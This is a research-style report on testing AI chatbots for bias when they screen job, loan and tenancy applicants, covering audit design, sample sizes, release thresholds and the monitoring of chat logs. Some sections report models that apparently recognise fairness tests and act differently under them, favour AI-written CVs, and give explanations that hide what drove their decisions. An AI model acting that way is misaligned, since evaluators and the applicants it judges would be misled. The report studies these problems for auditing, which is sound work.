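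The gaps may be larger than a loan officer using these models would see. The applications had no credit scores or savings, so the models had little information apart from the neighbourhood, and the prompt stated its minority population as a percentage. The testers also used a prompt format that the models weren't trained on. Developers could repeat the audit on their largest models with fuller applications, which Agarwal and colleagues couldn't afford.

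Gao and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B in their hiring audit, where it had the strongest preference for Black names of all fourteen models. In the mortgage audit, it had the largest gap against minority neighbourhoods. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will treat loan applicants fairly because it did well on CVs, or even because it showed the opposite bias there.

### Tenancy

No published audit seems to test how a general-purpose model chooses among tenants for a private landlord. DiscrimEval's rental scenario is only one short description and a yes-or-no question, and Tamkin and colleagues used it to test a model from 2023.

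Recent housing studies examine other decisions. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) is about racial steering, the practice of pointing home-seekers of different races towards different areas. It cites a 2024 audit in which GPT-4 did this. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) tests how well models predict housing placements from social workers' notes. Neither study would show a developer how a model responds when a landlord with three flats pastes in twelve enquiries from prospective tenants.

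The method would need little adapting. Testers could write enquiries with the same income, job and references, and change the name, mention a child, or say a housing voucher will cover part of the rent. The voucher test would be particularly useful because SafeRent's score allegedly ignored the value of vouchers. Real enquiries are harder to obtain than job adverts or the mortgage records that the US publishes, which may be partly why nobody has done this.

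### Models that can ask for more information

An agent that sorts a manager's inbox could treat applicants unequally before it decides anything, for example by asking only some of them for an extra reference. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in hiring, lending and medical triage. Each profile has six versions, with names that suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model decides on each version in a separate request.

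The testers vary the instructions. In one condition the model decides directly, in another it reasons step by step, and in a third it plays an advocate and a sceptic who have to agree. In the fourth, which matters most here, it may request one more piece of information before deciding. The model makes its decision in the same reply, without receiving that information. The test can therefore show which applicants face extra questions, but not what happens after they answer.

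In the hiring test, Claude Haiku requested more information in 10 of 60 decisions about Black women, 8 of 60 about Black men, 6 of 60 about white men and 5 of 60 for each of the other three groups. Chance could easily produce these differences. When the testers shuffled the group labels at random, the spread was at least this large about 78% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B asked for more information far more often, in 42% to 50% of its hiring decisions, again without a clear difference between groups. With so few decisions, these results can't rule out a modest bias.

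Morla and colleagues also corrected a mistake of their own that other testers could easily make. In an earlier draft, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups' scores with the gap between two answers to an identical request. The first gap was about 2.4 times the second, and they took this for bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers tend to be further apart than two random numbers are. Two dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1. For typical random scores, the ratio is about 2.25 without any bias, so nearly the whole finding disappeared.

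With the correction, consistent differences between groups appeared in 4 of 34 combinations of model, field and instructions. All four were in hiring, and white men's names scored lowest in each, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Three of the four models came from Anthropic, so the results are weak evidence about other companies' models.

No lending result was significant, even for Llama-3.1-8B, which had treated neighbourhoods very differently in the mortgage audit. The lending test had only twelve loan profiles, but the contrast suggests that changing names alone may miss a bias that other application details would trigger.

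### A test plan for developers

A developer could combine these methods into a test to run before every release. The numbers below are illustrative.

#### Choosing the decisions

The developer can start with the decisions shown in its own tutorials and adverts, since people are likely to copy them. It can use a model to generate more, as in DiscrimEval, and take realistic details from public job adverts and mortgage records. Suppose it settles on ten decisions, covering six kinds of job, two kinds of loan, and lettings by a small landlord and a large one. For each decision, a person should check that the invented applications make sense and confirm which answer is good for the applicant.

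The test also needs to vary the applicants' traits. This example uses Black and white names, men and women, and ages 35 and 60. Some applications should indicate the trait through other details, such as a neighbourhood or a membership, because of what the mortgage audit found.

Some details are harder to classify. If the chatbot marks CV 9 down for its career break, one employer might call that a reasonable judgement about recent experience and another discrimination against carers. A developer can measure the effect of the break, but has to decide for itself whether to count it as a failure.

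#### Writing the requests

Most of the audits above ask a model about one person at a time and require a fixed form of answer, but the manager pastes in twelve CVs and asks for the best four. To test that, the developer can keep eleven CVs the same, give the twelfth a man's name in one run and a woman's in another, and record whether it makes the shortlist each time. The order of the CVs must stay the same within each pair of runs and change between pairs, because models can favour the first candidate on a list as much as they favoured any group in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026).

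Each decision should have perhaps five requests, in the casual wording people actually use:

- "Which four should I interview?"
- "Give each of these a percentage."
- "Summarise each one in sixty words."
- "What salary should I offer this person?"
- "Put the promising ones in a folder."

For a landlord or loan officer, the tester would ask about a deposit or an interest rate instead of a salary. Summaries need their own measure, such as how often they mention the career break or the experience of running a dispatch desk under each name.

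#### Setting the sample size

Only pairs with two different answers reveal anything about a gap. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the number of pairs needed is roughly

7.84 × (share of pairs with different answers) ÷ (gap)²

GPT-3.5 gave different answers in 5.8% of the pairs in the hiring audit. At that rate, detecting a gap of two percentage points takes about 1,140 pairs, and detecting a gap of one point takes about 4,550. A test with unrelated applicants might need about 8,100 in each group to detect the two-point gap.

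Chatbots don't always give the same answer to the same question, which can greatly increase the number of pairs needed. If CV 9 makes the shortlist half the time whatever the name, half of all pairs will differ by chance, and detecting a one-point gap takes about 39,000 pairs. The developer should run a small pilot to measure how much the answers vary. It can also send each request several times and average the answers. Morla and colleagues recommend three repeats for their score-based test.

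In the calmer case, ten decisions, five requests and three traits make 150 comparisons. At 4,550 pairs per comparison and two requests per pair, the test needs about 1.4 million requests, slightly fewer than Keita and colleagues planned for their study. Morla and colleagues paid about $2.20 for 1,080 requests to a small Claude model. At that price, the test would cost about $2,800. Twelve CVs are much longer than the profiles Morla and colleagues used, and larger models cost more. But even fifty times that sum would be only $140,000, so cost is a poor reason for a large developer not to test.

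Before relying on the results, the testers should plant a known bias, for instance by changing some of the "yes" answers for women to "no", and check that their analysis finds it. They should also keep some applications out of the developer's training data, so that the model can't learn the test.

#### Reading the results

With 150 comparisons, seven or eight will look significant by chance even if the model is perfectly fair. The developer can retest the significant ones with new applicants, since a real gap should appear again.

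The test should also look at each job separately. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* describes an audit of a vendor's screening software. Researchers found no adverse impact when they pooled all the jobs, but when they examined each job separately, they found that 26% of Black applicants had applied for positions where the software disadvantaged Black people. A chatbot that favoured men for warehouse jobs and women for office jobs could likewise appear fair on average.

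#### Deciding on the release

The developer should write down its limits before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to find a reason why each bad result is acceptable. Suppose it will tolerate a gap of one percentage point in either direction. With 4,550 pairs and the same 5.8% of differing answers, each result has a margin of error of about 0.7 points:

| Measured gap | Plausible range | Decision |
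|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | −0.5 to 0.9 | Release |
| 1.2 points | 0.5 to 1.9 | Test more pairs first |
| 2.1 points | 1.4 to 2.8 | Delay the release and change the model |

The developer has to rerun the whole test after a change, because a fix can make something else worse. When Agarwal and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to comply with the law against lending discrimination, its average gap in refusals grew from 4.1 to 6.8 points, and it also used "other" as a reason more unequally.

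Delaying a release isn't always fairer. If the new model has a gap of 1.5 points and the model it would replace has a gap of 3 points, applicants are better off with the new one while the developer works to narrow its gap. The rule could permit a release that reduces the gap, and set a date by which the developer must bring it under the limit.

Statistics can't determine whether one point is the right limit. The limit could be stricter because even small gaps add up across millions of users, or looser because the employers in the field experiment had a gap of about two points. Statistics also can't determine whether a gap in favour of a group that employers have long rejected is as bad as a gap against it, or whether a serious bias in one rare job should delay the release of a model that is fair in all the others. If a developer publishes its limits and its reasons, applicants, employers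 and regulators can at least challenge them. Morla and colleagues also warn against treating a pass on a test like theirs as clearance to use a model for real decisions.

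## Whether test results hold in everyday use

A model that passes a decision audit has treated invented applicants alike under prompts that testers wrote. A warehouse manager using the model to hire writes her own prompt and pastes in twelve real CVs and an advert that no tester has seen. The audit predicts how the model will treat her applicants only if the model behaves similarly in both situations, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

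### The format of the question

Audits of language models often contradict each other. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits. Two found that models favoured women and ethnic minorities, four found the opposite and two had mixed results. Some audits reached different results for the same model, GPT-3.5.

Lukk suspected that the format of the question affected the results, and tested this with 600 invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. Fourteen models rated the appeals one at a time, ranked them side by side, or divided $10,000 among the claimants. On a five-point rating scale, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants scored 0.06 and 0.05 points higher. In the rankings, Black claimants had no clear advantage, and Asian claimants placed an average of 0.067 places below white claimants, or about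 one place in every fifteen lists. These effects are tiny, but most earlier audits used ratings, while a manager who wants a shortlist is asking for something closer to a ranking.

In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the same reversal happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took twelve invented profiles for each field from Morla and colleagues and put 40 names on each, ten for each of four racial groups. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each application from 1 to 5, gave it a yes or no, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed.

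The reversal didn't appear. The testers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men, in each field and format. None of these 36 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the models rated applications with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with white names, about half of Lukk's figure. They shortlisted 56% of all applications, and the rates for Black and white names differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Having the models submit their decisions through software commands, as an agent would, made no difference either.

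Being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by an average of 0.11 places, or one place in about every nine lists. That is roughly twice the largest group difference in the rankings, although the estimates are too uncertain to show that position matters more than race or sex. The order in which the manager pastes the CVs could therefore affect her shortlist as much as the names on them.

To see how small a gap their test could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps of known sizes in the triage rankings. Their analysis measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It couldn't reliably tell gaps of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. The first hiring rankings were also too imprecise to exclude a penalty as small as Lukk's, so Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 sets of applicants. This ruled out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 places. The smallest gaps the test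 could reliably detect were about 0.13 places in lending and 0.23 in triage, so it could have missed a penalty of Lukk's size in either.

Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reported a bias that their own test design had created. When they reworded the rating instruction, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications more often. When they compared the names on the same applications, the effect of the wording fell to 0.01.

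### Whether models recognise a test

A paired test is easy to spot, because no employer receives the same CV under four names. Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models sets of four CVs that differed only in the name, with one name from each racial group, and the models ranked all four applicants equally every time.

To find out whether the models had recognised the test, researchers showed each model its own earlier request in a new chat and asked what the request was for. The models always identified it as a test of fairness or bias when choosing from a list of answers, and did so 89% of the time when answering in their own words.

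This suggests that the models behaved better because they thought they were being tested, but a simpler explanation is that they ranked equal applicants equally, as the instructions allowed. They also gave equal ranks whenever four applicants from the same group differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they described those sets as fairness tests just as often. In either case, the ties are weak evidence of how the models would help a manager shortlist four applicants from twelve different CVs.

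The disguised version used four different profiles in each set, from strong to weak. The testers rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality. A simplified rotation looks like this:

| Set | Strongest CV | Second | Third | Weakest CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White name | Black name | Hispanic name | Asian name |
| 2 | Black name | Hispanic name | Asian name | White name |
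| 3 | Hispanic name | Asian name | White name | Black name |
| 4 | Asian name | White name | Black name | Hispanic name |

In any one set, differences between the CVs could explain the whole ranking. Across all four sets, each group gets every CV once, so a model whose rankings don't depend on names should give each group the same average rank. The testers also rotated the order of the list.

The models never ranked everyone equally in these sets. In their own words, they described only 2% of the sets as fairness tests. When choosing from a list, they picked that description for 70% of the sets, but they also picked it for 74% of similar sets with no racial difference, so the list seems to have suggested the answer.

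Lukk found that disguising the test changed how models divided money among claimants. The typical model split the $10,000 equally every time when the appeals differed only in the names, but in the disguised version it did so in only 2% of the sets that varied race. The average gap between white claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk considers several explanations, including that models recognise the test and that equal shares are the right answer for identical appeals. Under any of them, a test that varies only the names understates the gaps that appear when applicants differ in other ways.

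The reason people gave for needing money mattered much more than their names. Claimants who blamed outside causes, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those who blamed their own choice, such as quitting a job. A developer that varies only the names on CVs could miss a similar effect in hiring. The applicant with CV 9 might fare differently depending on whether the CV explains the fourteen-month break.

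### Details that bring a gap back

Test prompts are usually short, whereas a manager might paste in the whole job advert, including a paragraph about what the company is like. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested the effect of such details. They took more than a hundred real CVs from IT workers and changed the names and pronouns to suggest Black or white men or women. Eight models then decided whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

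With a bare prompt, the average racial gap was 2 percentage points or less in every model tested. Karvonen and Marks then added the employer's name, the location and text about company culture from its careers page to the prompt. With Meta's page, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o chose Black candidates more often than white ones, by 7 to 9 points on average. Mistral Small did so by nearly 12 points. The models also favoured women, usually by less. Text from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's page barely changed the result.

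The effects were hard to predict. The gap from Meta's page mostly disappeared when models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning first. It came back, at about 5 to 8 points, when the prompt added that over 200 people had applied and only ten could be interviewed.

Removing names from CVs didn't solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymous CVs saying that the candidate belonged to a university's alumni network. Four models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory, with an average gap of up to 7.6 points. The universities also differ in other ways, so race may not explain the whole gap.

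#### Why the instructions failed

None of the four instructions worked reliably. Here are the gaps in favour of Black candidates with Meta's details, in percentage points:

| Instruction | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder that discrimination is illegal | 11.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Warning against favouring or penalising any group | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
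| Request to check for hidden assumptions | 7.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 14.9 |
| Long statement on equal treatment | 9.6 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 13.0 |

The warning from DiscrimEval did best on Mistral Small and nearly worst on Gemini. Karvonen and Marks point out that a model told to disregard information still has it, and that nobody can test every combination of instruction, advert and CV. They included an instruction in every prompt, so their results don't show whether the instructions narrowed the gaps at all.

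Part of the explanation may be that the bare prompt made acceptance too easy. With it, Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates, which left few close enough to the cutoff for a name to matter. With Meta's details, it accepted 40%. The manager's request for four people out of twelve is stricter still.

The models' explanations did not reveal the gap. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name and pronouns changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. One of these CVs described about 20 years of IT work, largely in the military. The model recommended an interview despite the CV's poor format when it carried a Black woman's name, but rejected it for its outdated format and government background when it carried a white man's name. A manager who read only one of these explanations would probably find it sensible.

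#### Changing the model from the inside

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing how the models process the text. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at each layer. Karvonen and Marks fed the models short descriptions of people, averaged the activations for each racial group, and took the difference between the averages. This difference gives a direction in which the activations shift when the person's race changes. They found a direction for sex in the same way.

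While the model reads a CV, the method moves the activations to the midpoint between the two groups:

new activations = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list of numbers, u is the direction (scaled to a length of one), v·u measures how far v lies along it, and b is the midpoint. Suppose descriptions of white people average 2 on the race direction and descriptions of Black people average 6, so b is 4. If a word in a CV has a value of 5.5, the method changes it to 4 and doesn't change anything unrelated to that direction. It repeats this for every word at every layer.

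Karvonen and Marks tried this on four models whose internal workings are open to outsiders. In the table, a positive gap favours Black candidates and a negative one favours white candidates, in percentage points:

| Model | Accepted, bare prompt | Accepted, Meta's details | Gap, bare prompt | Gap, Meta's details | Gap after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
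| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 54% | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Small | 87% | 40% | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

The change also shrank the gaps that university names produced, even though the descriptions used to find the race direction contained nothing about alumni networks. This suggests that the change affects more than the model's response to people's names.

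The change had drawbacks, particularly for Gemma-3 12B, whose score on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points. The other three models lost about one point or less. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B also accepted 67% of candidates after the change, up from 54%. The gaps in the table are averages over the four instructions, and under one of them Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

A developer could build this method into its model, so it would work in a manager's private chat without her doing anything. But the developer has to know which trait to neutralise. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two sexes, and nobody has shown that the method would protect someone who took time off to care for a parent.

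### Equal treatment by a poor judge

A model that gave every applicant the same score would pass a fairness test but be useless to the manager. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, found something close to this in a free, public chatbot.

Webster tested 13 versions of eight free chatbot services, each time opening a new chat, as a manager might, and asking for a CV to be scored out of 100. The three CVs were from a strong candidate for a finance job, a reasonable one for an HR job and a weak one for a senior job in fraud prevention. Some chatbots' scores changed with the name, but in no consistent direction. Gemini's fast version scored the fraud-prevention CV 8 to 24 points lower with a name than without one, whatever race or sex the name suggested. Grok's fast version gave the finance and HR CVs the same average score for every group of names.

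Webster then submitted the CVs for the wrong jobs. These were two chatbots' scores for the HR job:

| CV | ChatGPT, fast version | Grok, fast version |
|---|---|---|
| HR | 83 | 92 |
| Fraud prevention | 61 | 92 |
| Finance | 24 | 89 |

Grok treated names equally, but this looks less impressive given that it also treated different qualifications almost equally. It gave a service worker's CV 15 points for the finance job, but gave 92 to a similar CV stuffed with finance terms, which included a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. The score of 15 shows that Grok could reject a candidate based on the text, but it seems to have relied heavily on vocabulary.

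These were free versions from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. Webster's proposal to test both whether a model treats groups alike and whether it can tell suitable applicants from unsuitable ones still applies. A developer could add a few mismatched and keyword-stuffed CVs to its fairness test with little extra work. Grok's problem affects Vohra and Ravikiran's clean result less, since the hiring ratings in their study varied widely between applications.

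### A preference for AI-written CVs

The manager's applicants may have used a chatbot too. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 CVs that people had written before chatbots became common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every CV, and each model then chose between its own summary and the original.

After statistical adjustment for writing quality, the five larger models preferred their own summaries to the person's by 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means that a model chooses its own summary 91% of the time and the person's 9%. Measures of writing quality are imperfect, so three of the models' choices were also compared with those of human judges. Those models generally chose their own summaries even when the judges preferred the person's.

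In a simulated shortlist, five candidates each appeared twice, once with each kind of summary, and competed for four places. The AI-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. The models saw only the summaries in the main comparison, so the effect might be smaller with a full CV. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Still, Privacy International found in 2026 that two recruitment platforms gave higher scores to CVs written by ChatGPT.

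GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, so "self-preference" isn't always the right name for this, and an applicant may benefit from using any chatbot whose style the manager's chatbot favours.

Telling the models to ignore who wrote the text reduced the preference from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. Xu and colleagues did better, reducing it to between 23 and 30 points by letting each large model vote alongside two very small ones. But this lower preference may hide Webster's problem again, since a small model could show little preference because it hardly distinguishes good summaries from bad ones.

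An ordinary paired test can't detect a model's preference for AI-written CVs, because both applicants have the same text. If applicants who write their own CVs tend to be older, the manager's shortlist could disadvantage older people even though the model doesn't use age. A developer can check for this by giving half of its invented applicants human-written CVs with the same qualifications.

### Whether auditors look in the right places

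Auditors focus mostly on hiring and lending. The 506 cases collected by Alexander and colleagues cover all 17 kinds of activity in the American Time Use Survey, and some patterns recur in unrelated situations. GPT-5.4 chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, 40% of the time when it played Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, compared with 57% when it played white, Black and Asian people. On a sample of 306 cases, two other models put the groups in broadly the same order as GPT-5.4 more than nine times out of ten.

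Small choices like these could matter when an agent handles a landlord's enquiries. If it sent some people an application form and others a casual text, the second group would have less paperwork to support a complaint. This is speculation because the model in the atlas only role-played the people involved.

The researchers also asked 500 American adults which cases most deserved review. Participants compared two cases at a time and made 8,010 choices in total. When different people saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Their combined choices still produced a usable ranking, with a case about socialising before a job interview at the top. The kind of activity explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority, and people consistently gave larger gaps more priority only in the cases about politics.

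Participants did not reliably flag gender stereotypes. In one case, the model had women set off an outdoor siren more often than men when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected to the portrayal of women as fearful, but another thought it fitted. Participants also gave low priority to many gender cases, including one in which every non-binary person made the same choice. A developer that tested only the cases the public flagged would therefore miss stereotypes the public shares.

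Auditors still have reason to test hiring rather than switch to tasks such as name tags and bedtime stories, because the atlas doesn't measure how common bias is, and losing a job or a home does more harm than most of the outcomes in it. The atlas is more useful as a source of ideas for extra tests. Private tenancy is the more obvious gap, since it still seems to have no audit of its own.

### Why some audits find gaps and others don't

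Sample size explains some of the disagreement. Vohra and Ravikiran tested Qwen3.5-397B, as did Gao and colleagues in their fourteen-model hiring audit. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by 1.04 percentage points, or about 250 of their 24,024 pairs. Vohra and Ravikiran collected only 120 yes-or-no hiring decisions per racial group from each model. A one-point gap would be about one decision, so their test couldn't confirm or refute such a small difference for Qwen alone.

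The prompt probably matters more for the larger gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran's prompt introduced each item only as an application under review, with no employer or company culture. Karvonen and Marks also found little racial bias with a bare prompt, so the two results don't conflict. The newer models may be less sensitive to company details, but Vohra and Ravikiran didn't test that.

Results also depend on how a test indicates an applicant's race. Vohra and Ravikiran used only names in their lending test, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found the large gaps in their mortgage audit when they changed the applicant's neighbourhood.

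In the audits, when recent models judge one job applicant at a time, the clear gaps mostly favour Black and female candidates. But that doesn't extend to mortgages or salaries, and the chatbots in Webster's study followed no single pattern, so it would be risky for a developer to correct its model by assuming which groups it favours.

### What a developer can say after a test

After a clean result, a developer can say that the tested version of its model showed no gap above a stated size with the jobs, prompts and clues it used. Vohra and Ravikiran, for example, found that with a minimal prompt, their five models together didn't rank applicants with Black names more than 0.052 places below equally qualified applicants with white names. That isn't enough to claim that the models are fair in hiring. A developer could say more if it also used disguised comparisons and realistic adverts, recovered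 a planted gap, and checked that the model prefers suitable applicants.

A bad result requires fewer assumptions. If the gap appears again with new applicants, and the testers have ruled out mistakes such as putting one group's names on weaker CVs, the developer can say that its model treats people differently under at least one plausible prompt. That is enough reason to start on a fix, but it doesn't show how many real applicants have lost out, or whether the gap would be as large, or even in the same direction, with a manager's own wording. To estimate that, the developer would need to know what managers type.

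## Whether developers can detect these uses

When the warehouse manager asks for the best four of twelve CVs, her request and the CVs pass through the developer's servers. The developer could learn how managers word such requests and build its tests around them. But people send chatbots millions of messages a day, too many for staff to read, and the ones about applicants are full of other people's personal details. Developers can instead have a model read the chats and show staff only the patterns. This can show roughly how often people ask about applicants, but it is a poor way to establish that a particular user rejected somebody.

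### Studying chats without reading them

The best-documented system is Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works. If the manager's chat were in the sample, the steps would be roughly these:

1. A model reads the chat and answers set questions about it, leaving out private details. Each answer is called a facet. One might be "The user wants a shortlist of applicants for a warehouse job."
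2. Software turns that sentence into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups it with similar sentences from other chats.
3. Clio drops any group that has too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, such as "Compare job applicants and recommend whom to interview".
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
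6. Staff browse the summaries, which Clio arranges from broad topics down to narrow ones.

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. Their definition of private information included anything that would identify a small organisation, such as a business with 15 people.

In a test on almost 20,000 invented chats with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is a good result for broad topics, but it doesn't show whether Clio can tell a recruiter from an applicant.

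A general Clio run could easily miss rare decisions. Suppose one chat in 50,000 is from a landlord choosing a tenant. A sample of 250,000 chats would contain about five, and Clio would probably drop such a small group. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic dealt with a similar problem by having Claude pick out conversations about politics and voting and running Clio on those alone. A developer could do the same for hiring, lending and tenancy. Ten million chats would contain about 200 from landlords, which might be enough for a group. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a full run costs about $49 per 100,000 chats, so even a full run on ten million would cost about $4,900 at 2024 prices.

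### What the usage studies count

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published large studies of what people do with their chatbots. None of these studies gives a figure for choosing or rejecting applicants, and their categories generally can't separate that use from writing a job advert.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* introduces what the company calls the largest study of consumer use to date. One of the study's categories for work messages is "making decisions and solving problems", which the Harvard Gazette (2025) reports is among the most common in nearly every occupation. That category could include both a manager choosing whom to interview and a salesperson choosing which customer to ring first.

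OpenAI's newer study, *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), looks more closely at jobs. It covers more than 800,000 work messages from US users in eight occupations, including human resources. A model matched each message to one activity in the US government's database of occupations. The researchers then checked whether that activity belonged to the sender's own occupation, to another one, or to most occupations.

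Chin and Richmond found that 16.8% of messages concerned another occupation's work. Among people with a typical number of messages, the share was 18.9% in workspaces with two to five ChatGPT seats and 16.3% in those with more than 100. They suggest that people in small organisations may turn to AI when they have no specialist to ask. That explanation fits the warehouse manager fairly well, since her firm's only HR officer mostly handles payroll. But they don't report how often people outside HR take on hiring, and their study doesn't cover warehouse managers or private landlords as occupations. They also assign each message only one activity, so they miss part of the work when somebody asks for an advert and a shortlist together.

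The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), part of a series on how people use Claude, found that 1.9% of a sample of API traffic from August 2025 involved processing "business & recruitment data". (An API lets a company's software send requests to a model directly.) This is the closest the series came to a recruitment figure, but the category includes other business data, and some of the recruitment traffic could come from products built openly for screening.

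The latest report in the series, from June 2026, sorts what Claude produces into more than 30 types. Anthropic (2026) found that 20% of work conversations produced documents or reports and 6% produced analyses or summaries. The manager's shortlist might fall into either category, as might a sales report or notes on a contract. Anthropic points out that the type of output doesn't reveal its purpose.

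Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which a Stanford group studied about 250,000 conversations and found that people delegated "consequential" tasks in more than half of them. The group counted any work that affects others or is hard to undo as consequential. That category is much broader than decisions about jobs, homes and credit, so the result doesn't show how often people use Claude to judge applicants.

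#### A question that could separate them

The text of a chat often does distinguish an advert from a rejection, so a developer could get a better figure by asking about it directly. It could have the model answer this for every conversation: "What does the user want done about applications for a job, a home or credit?" The possible answers might be:

- Assess, compare or choose among other people
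- Improve the user's own application
- Write an advert, a form or a policy
- Complete an exercise, a test or a piece of fiction
- Something else, or unclear

Without the last option, every chat containing a CV would have to count as some kind of decision, and a developer would find far too many decisions. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will give an answer even when a conversation contains almost no evidence for one. In its example, when asked about attitudes to running, Claude decides that someone dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations.

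The wording of the questions also needs testing on chats that people can read. The outside researchers tried theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. WildChat contains more casual and creative use, so it may be a poor test of questions meant to identify loan officers.

### Why most flags would be wrong

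Even with a good question, rare decisions are hard to pick out one by one. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a consequential decision about an applicant. A classifier, a program that labels each chat, catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all the others. These figures are invented, but they would make it a fairly good classifier. In 100,000 conversations, it would produce these results:

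| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about applicants | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other conversations | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, or about 9%, are correct. The classifier labels 99% of all conversations correctly, but ordinary conversations are so common that the ones it flags by mistake outnumber the real decisions ten to one.

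#### Correcting the count

The developer can still estimate how common the decisions are, because it can subtract the false alarms it expects:

share of decisions = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the estimate is (1.094% − 1%) ÷ (95% − 1%), or 0.1%, which is correct. But the formula works only if the developer knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the real rate were 1.1%, a developer assuming 1% would estimate 0.21%, about twice the true figure. If the real rate were 0.9%, the estimate would fall just below zero. Measuring the rate to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 950,000 correctly labelled conversations.

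Checking a random sample of the flags takes far less work. If reviewers looked at 1,000 flagged conversations, they would find about 87 real decisions. Multiplying the share of conversations flagged by the share of flags that are correct, then dividing by the catch rate, gives 1.094% × 8.7% ÷ 95%, or 0.1% again, with a margin of error that puts the figure between about 0.08% and 0.12%. The developer would still need to know the catch rate, because the missed decisions aren't among the flags. If the classifier caught only 70% of real decisions instead of 95%, the estimate would be about a quarter too low.

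An estimate like this is good enough to choose tests. The developer could find out whether managers mostly ask for scores, shortlists or summaries, how many CVs they paste in, and whether they include the company's own description of itself. The description could matter because Karvonen and Marks found much larger racial gaps once their prompts included such text. If most landlords ask about one tenant at a time, the developer could give less weight to rankings in its tenancy test.

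#### Why a flag can't justify a penalty

If the developer automatically suspended every flagged account, it would wrongly suspend 999 people for every 95 it caught. Many of those wrongly suspended would probably be job applicants, whom the system is meant to protect, and they could lose the help they use to apply. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV or job application, perhaps because those documents contain a lot of personal information.

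A second check would help. If another classifier had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep about 90 of the real decisions and only 10 of the false alarms, so 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. The actual share would probably be lower, because the two classifiers would make many of the same mistakes on ambiguous requests, such as one to rate a CV out of 100.

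Even a correct flag doesn't show that the use was undeclared. The manager's chat would look the same if her employer had approved the use, tested it and kept a record. Tamkin and colleagues say Anthropic takes no automatic action based only on Clio's groups, and that authorised staff review suspicious groups first.

### What the logs leave out

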